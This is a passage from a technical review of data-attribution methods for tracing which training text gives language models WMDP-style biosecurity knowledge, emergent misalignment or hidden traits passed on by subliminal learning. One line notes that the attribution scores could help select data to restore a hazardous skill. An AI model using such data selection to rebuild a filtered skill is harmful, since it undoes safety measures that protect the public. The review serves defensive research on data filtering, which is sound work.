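|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 99% |

The methods agree in the steep direction. In the flat direction, the influence function moves the parameters about a hundred times further, because it assumes that training continues until they converge. Damping of 1/(ηK), here 0.1, would correct most of this difference. SOURCE therefore also provides a value for the damping constant, which researchers otherwise choose by hand.

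SOURCE can treat pretraining and annealing as separate stages. In principle, it could estimate whether a model would have learned hazardous facts from scientific papers during annealing if it had not already learned them from web pages in pretraining. Bae, Lin and colleagues tested it only on networks of up to 120 million parameters. With the six checkpoints they used, the standard version takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC.

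### Accuracy and cost

In June 2026, *Bergson*, a paper about an open-source attribution library, compared four attribution methods on the small version of GPT-2. The researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text and retrained it on 400 subsets of that text. They calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, for 50 test passages.

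| Method | LDS | What it needs from training |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | The whole run, under the researcher's control |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | A few checkpoints |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | The final model |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | The final model; stores compressed gradients |

The test probably favours MAGIC. It follows Ilyas and Engstrom's set-up, which keeps the random choices fixed, and MAGIC predicts the behaviour of that exact run, while the other methods are designed to predict average behaviour across runs. Even so, the gap is very large. SOURCE uses more computation than EK-FAC but performs only modestly better.

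TrackStar's results also vary a lot between studies. On Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, its top passages had more than twice the effect of those found by keyword search. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, found the opposite on a GPT-2-style model they trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text. One further training step on the ten passages ranked highest by BM25, a keyword search method, changed the probability of a generated sentence by an average of 57% across 25 sentences. TrackStar's top ten changed it by 8.9%, and ten random passages changed it by 8.8%. They left out TrackStar's adjustment for the queries, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. Their measure also counted falls in probability as successes, not only rises.

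Their own method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model and trains one towards the query and the other away from it. It then ranks training passages by how differently the two copies predict them. This is close to the holdout-loss classifier Anthropic tried in its weapons filter. DABGO's ten passages changed the probability by 78%.

MAGIC is the hardest method to use on pretraining. One query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, that would equal three to five pretraining runs on 550 billion tokens. A developer could instead use the compute to retrain the model three to five times, leaving out a different block of text each time. MAGIC would give every document a score, while retraining would directly measure the effects of a few blocks chosen beforehand. Outsiders also can't use MAGIC to trace the pretraining of models such as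 Llama and Qwen, because they have only the finished parameters.

The compute needed per query matters less for a single skill, because a researcher can average the losses on all the test questions and trace the average as one query. However, this hides which documents support which questions. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) kept some of that detail by tracing a few well-chosen weighted combinations of queries, each in one backward pass, and estimating the scores for every query from the results. This works best when many questions depend on similar data. They tested it on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

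Even perfectly accurate slopes wouldn't solve the problem of repeated text. If two documents state the same fact, giving slightly less weight to one of them hardly changes the loss, so both would get scores near zero.

### Scoring tokens for biosecurity knowledge

*Bergson* includes the most direct attempt so far to trace a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Instead of pretraining a model, the researchers started with the 6.9-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained using the strong filter. They then taught it some of the missing material and traced what it learned.

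The researchers fine-tuned the model for about 1,000 steps on 130 million tokens, 0.02% as much text as in its original training. About 85% of the tokens came from the papers in the WMDP forget set, and the rest from ordinary annealing data. They used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so each saved state was much smaller than with full fine-tuning.

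The query was the combined loss on the robust subset of WMDP biology, which leaves out the questions that are easiest to guess. MAGIC scored every training token by how much it had raised or lowered that loss. The researchers then retrained the model twice, once without the 10% of tokens that had lowered the loss most and once without a random 10%.

| Tokens removed | Rise in test loss |
|---|---|
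| 10% with the highest scores | 0.062 |
| 10% at random | 0.003 |

Removing the top-scoring tokens had about 21 times the effect of random removal, so the scores clearly contain causal information. Random removal did little even though most of the text was about the hazardous subject, presumably because the remaining 90% contained much of the same information.

However, the effect was small in absolute terms. A rise of 0.062 in loss lowers the typical probability of the right answer by about 6%, for instance from 40% to 37.6%. *Bergson* doesn't give the change in the number of correct answers, the share of the improvement from fine-tuning that was lost, or an error range for the two losses.

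The researchers don't mention testing the model on separate questions. If they tested it on the same questions they used as the query, some high-scoring tokens may have helped with those questions, or with the wording of exam answers, more than with the subject. The deliberately false biology in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments also raised WMDP scores. The researchers could easily check for this by tracing half of the questions and testing the model on the other half.

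Bergson's training software removes a token by giving its loss a weight of zero. The model still reads the token as context, as in Rathi and Radford's loss masking. In their experiments on medicine, replacing the flagged tokens was more effective than masking their loss, so the 0.062 might understate the effect of full removal.

More important for a developer, the experiment covered only fine-tuning on text rich in the hazardous subject. In pretraining, such text is rare and spread among trillions of other tokens. The experiment also did not measure harm to neighbouring knowledge. The tokens that helped most with WMDP may also teach ordinary virology. If so, removing them would do the same damage as a broad filter.

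The researchers also compared their selection only with random removal, which is a weak baseline. Beating it doesn't justify using an attribution method if a subject classifier can do the same with a fraction of the compute. A document classifier would have been little use here because it would have flagged most of the text, but a token classifier like Rathi and Radford's could have selected a different 10% to remove. No published study appears to have compared attribution with a subject classifier on biosecurity data.

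*Bergson* recommends unrolled differentiation for filtering data such as biosecurity knowledge, where accuracy matters most, and TrackStar for large corpora. It gives settings for tracing WMDP biology through an open annealing corpus with a 3-billion-parameter model, but reports no results from that setup. The researchers did not release their fine-tuned model. They note that giving more weight to the tokens MAGIC identifies improves the benchmark score, so MAGIC's scores could also help someone choose data to restore a skill.

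### Harmful advice and a harmfulness classifier

The closest comparison between attribution and a classifier comes from research on emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, to behave badly in general. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Another language model classified about 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated test questions as misaligned.

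The researchers removed 20% of the examples using different methods and retrained the model 12 times for each method. They compared attribution with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| 20% most influential | About 40% |
| 20% least influential | Almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
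| 20% least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Attribution with EK-FAC was better than WildGuard at identifying which examples of bad advice affected the misalignment rate. This is encouraging for hazardous skills, where a subject classifier also puts many documents into one category. But WildGuard is a weak baseline for this task, because its makers designed it to distinguish harmful from harmless text, not to grade harmful examples. When half of the training examples were good advice, WildGuard recognised the bad half almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with EK-FAC did.

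Removing only the highest-scoring examples can leave misaligned behavior in place. With the most influential fifth of its training examples removed, the model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, because the remaining advice taught it much the same thing. Scores from one model also helped filter data for other models, but less effectively than for the model that produced them. EK-FAC did only slightly better than a simple comparison of gradients.

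Even this modest success contrasts with the earlier Alignment Forum experiments, in which attribution was mostly no better than random removal.

### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

A query made of particular answers can lead an attribution method to text that shares their words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the answer's loss with a direction v in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as being "evil". Their score for a training example z is

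∇(v · activations on q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Concept Influence measures how much training on a piece of text would make the model represent a given trait when it reads a query. For one query about violent revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups of training text about legal terms and tax relief, because those words appeared in the query, while Concept Influence pointed to text about criminality and historical oppression.

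Kowal and colleagues also tested two shortcuts. Projection Difference measures how much the activations on a training answer differ, along v, from those on the answer the model itself would have given. Vector Filter uses only the activations on the training answer. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, Projection Difference took 142 and Vector Filter took 57.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned, and retrained it on selected parts. Concept Influence separated the harmful data best in all four. On the insecure-code dataset, they report an "evil" score of about 1% after training on all the data and about 10% after training on a small, top-scoring subset. A small, concentrated part of a dataset can therefore have a much stronger effect than the whole.

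They also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38% to 67%, but also raised the rate of harmful answers by about two percentage points. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave a similar instruction score with noticeably fewer harmful answers. When the training and test subjects were very different, the shortcuts' performance dropped more than that of the full gradient methods.

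The shortcuts are less useful for tracing a hazardous skill than for tracing a trait. With a direction that represents virology, Vector Filter would be a subject classifier, much like the autoencoder features that Rathi and Radford used to label medical words. It would quickly find text about virology, but wouldn't show which of that text had taught the model anything.

### Safe text that resembles unsafe text

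*DATE-LM*, the benchmark that traces planted falsehoods, also tests whether attribution can find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless data include refusals of toxic requests, which look like unsafe examples but teach the model good behaviour. The table shows a score that combines precision and recall over all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect.

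| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of activations, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, a gradient method, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| EK-FAC, 1-billion-parameter model | 0.609 | 0.334 |

Adding the refusals hardly affected the classifiers but made the attribution methods, which ranked many refusals as unsafe, perform much worse. Deleting the refusals would have made the model less safe. In biosecurity, papers on vaccines and pathogen detection resemble hazardous papers in much the same way, so attribution could easily flag related knowledge that a developer wants to keep.

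Attribution did better on the planted falsehoods, where searching for the question's words doesn't help much. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, comparing gradients ranked 58% of the responsible documents in the top 50, compared with 24% for BM25. Comparing activations ranked 55% there and took less computation. Attribution seems most useful when a text's wording is a poor indication of what a model learns from it.

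### Text with no visible sign of what it teaches

Subliminal learning is the extreme case. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers, which contained no references to cats. The student sometimes took on the obsession, and could answer "Purrfect!" when asked about its favourite animal.

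*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists demonstrations of the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and two open models. As its title indicates, the paper attributes the effect to LoRA, so it may depend more on how researchers fine-tune a model than on the data alone. Whatever the cause, a subject classifier or a human reader would find nothing wrong with the numbers, but a method that measures their effect on the model might.

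This doesn't mean that lists of numbers could teach a model virology. The student model already knew what cats were and only acquired a preference. A model that has never read about a pathogen lacks the facts. The risk is more plausible for developers who train on text from another model, because a trait could spread through data that had passed every content filter.

### Judging attribution by pretraining decisions

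An attribution method can correlate highly with retraining and still not justify the compute it uses. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (November 2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues argued that researchers should judge attribution by whether it leads to better choices of pretraining data. A ranking of documents applies only to the run that produced it. If researchers can work out which property made the top documents influential, they can turn that property into a filter that takes little compute and test it on a new corpus. Matlin and colleagues say their position would be wrong if such a filter can't beat simpler ones at the same total compute, including the compute spent on attribution.

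They present no new experiments. Their main example is a 2025 study in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to reduce toxicity in a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents lowered it by 33% but worsened the model's perplexity by 21%.

Coalson and colleagues then looked at why the document scores had failed. Part of the scores came from common function words and a few odd tokens in harmless text. They subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic text and kept only tokens in dense clusters of high scores, about 2% of the total. Training models of up to a billion parameters against these tokens cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten, with little loss of fluency. The tokens they selected with the smallest model also worked for the larger ones.

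*Bergson* did not test neighbouring knowledge, and the same subtraction could help address that gap. A developer could score each token for both WMDP and general biology, then remove the tokens that matter much more for WMDP. This method would fail if tokens that scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that Coalson and colleagues reused the same corpus and never compared their method with a low-compute token classifier such as Rathi and Radford's. *DATE-LM*'s results on choosing pretraining data are less favourable to attribution. A 1-billion-parameter model averaged 49.8% on seven tests after further training on random text, 50.3% after training on text chosen by comparing gradients, and 50.6% after training on text chosen by a classifier of educational value. Compared with random selection, the gradient method used 11 times as much compute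 and the classifier used 7% more.

Engstrom and colleagues got better results when they repeatedly adjusted the training data using exact slopes. Their selection of fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B beat both earlier selection methods and training on all the data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) extends the approach to larger models. Its method calculates each document's weight from a few features instead of learning each weight separately, so it can also weight documents that arrive after training.

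In the same way, a developer could use a small model to learn which features mark influential biosecurity text, then filter a much larger corpus without repeating the tracing. Whether this would beat a subject classifier depends largely on whether the scores carry over to other models. Coalson and colleagues found that they did between sizes of the same kind of model on one corpus, but Paulo and colleagues found that they lost some of their value between different models.
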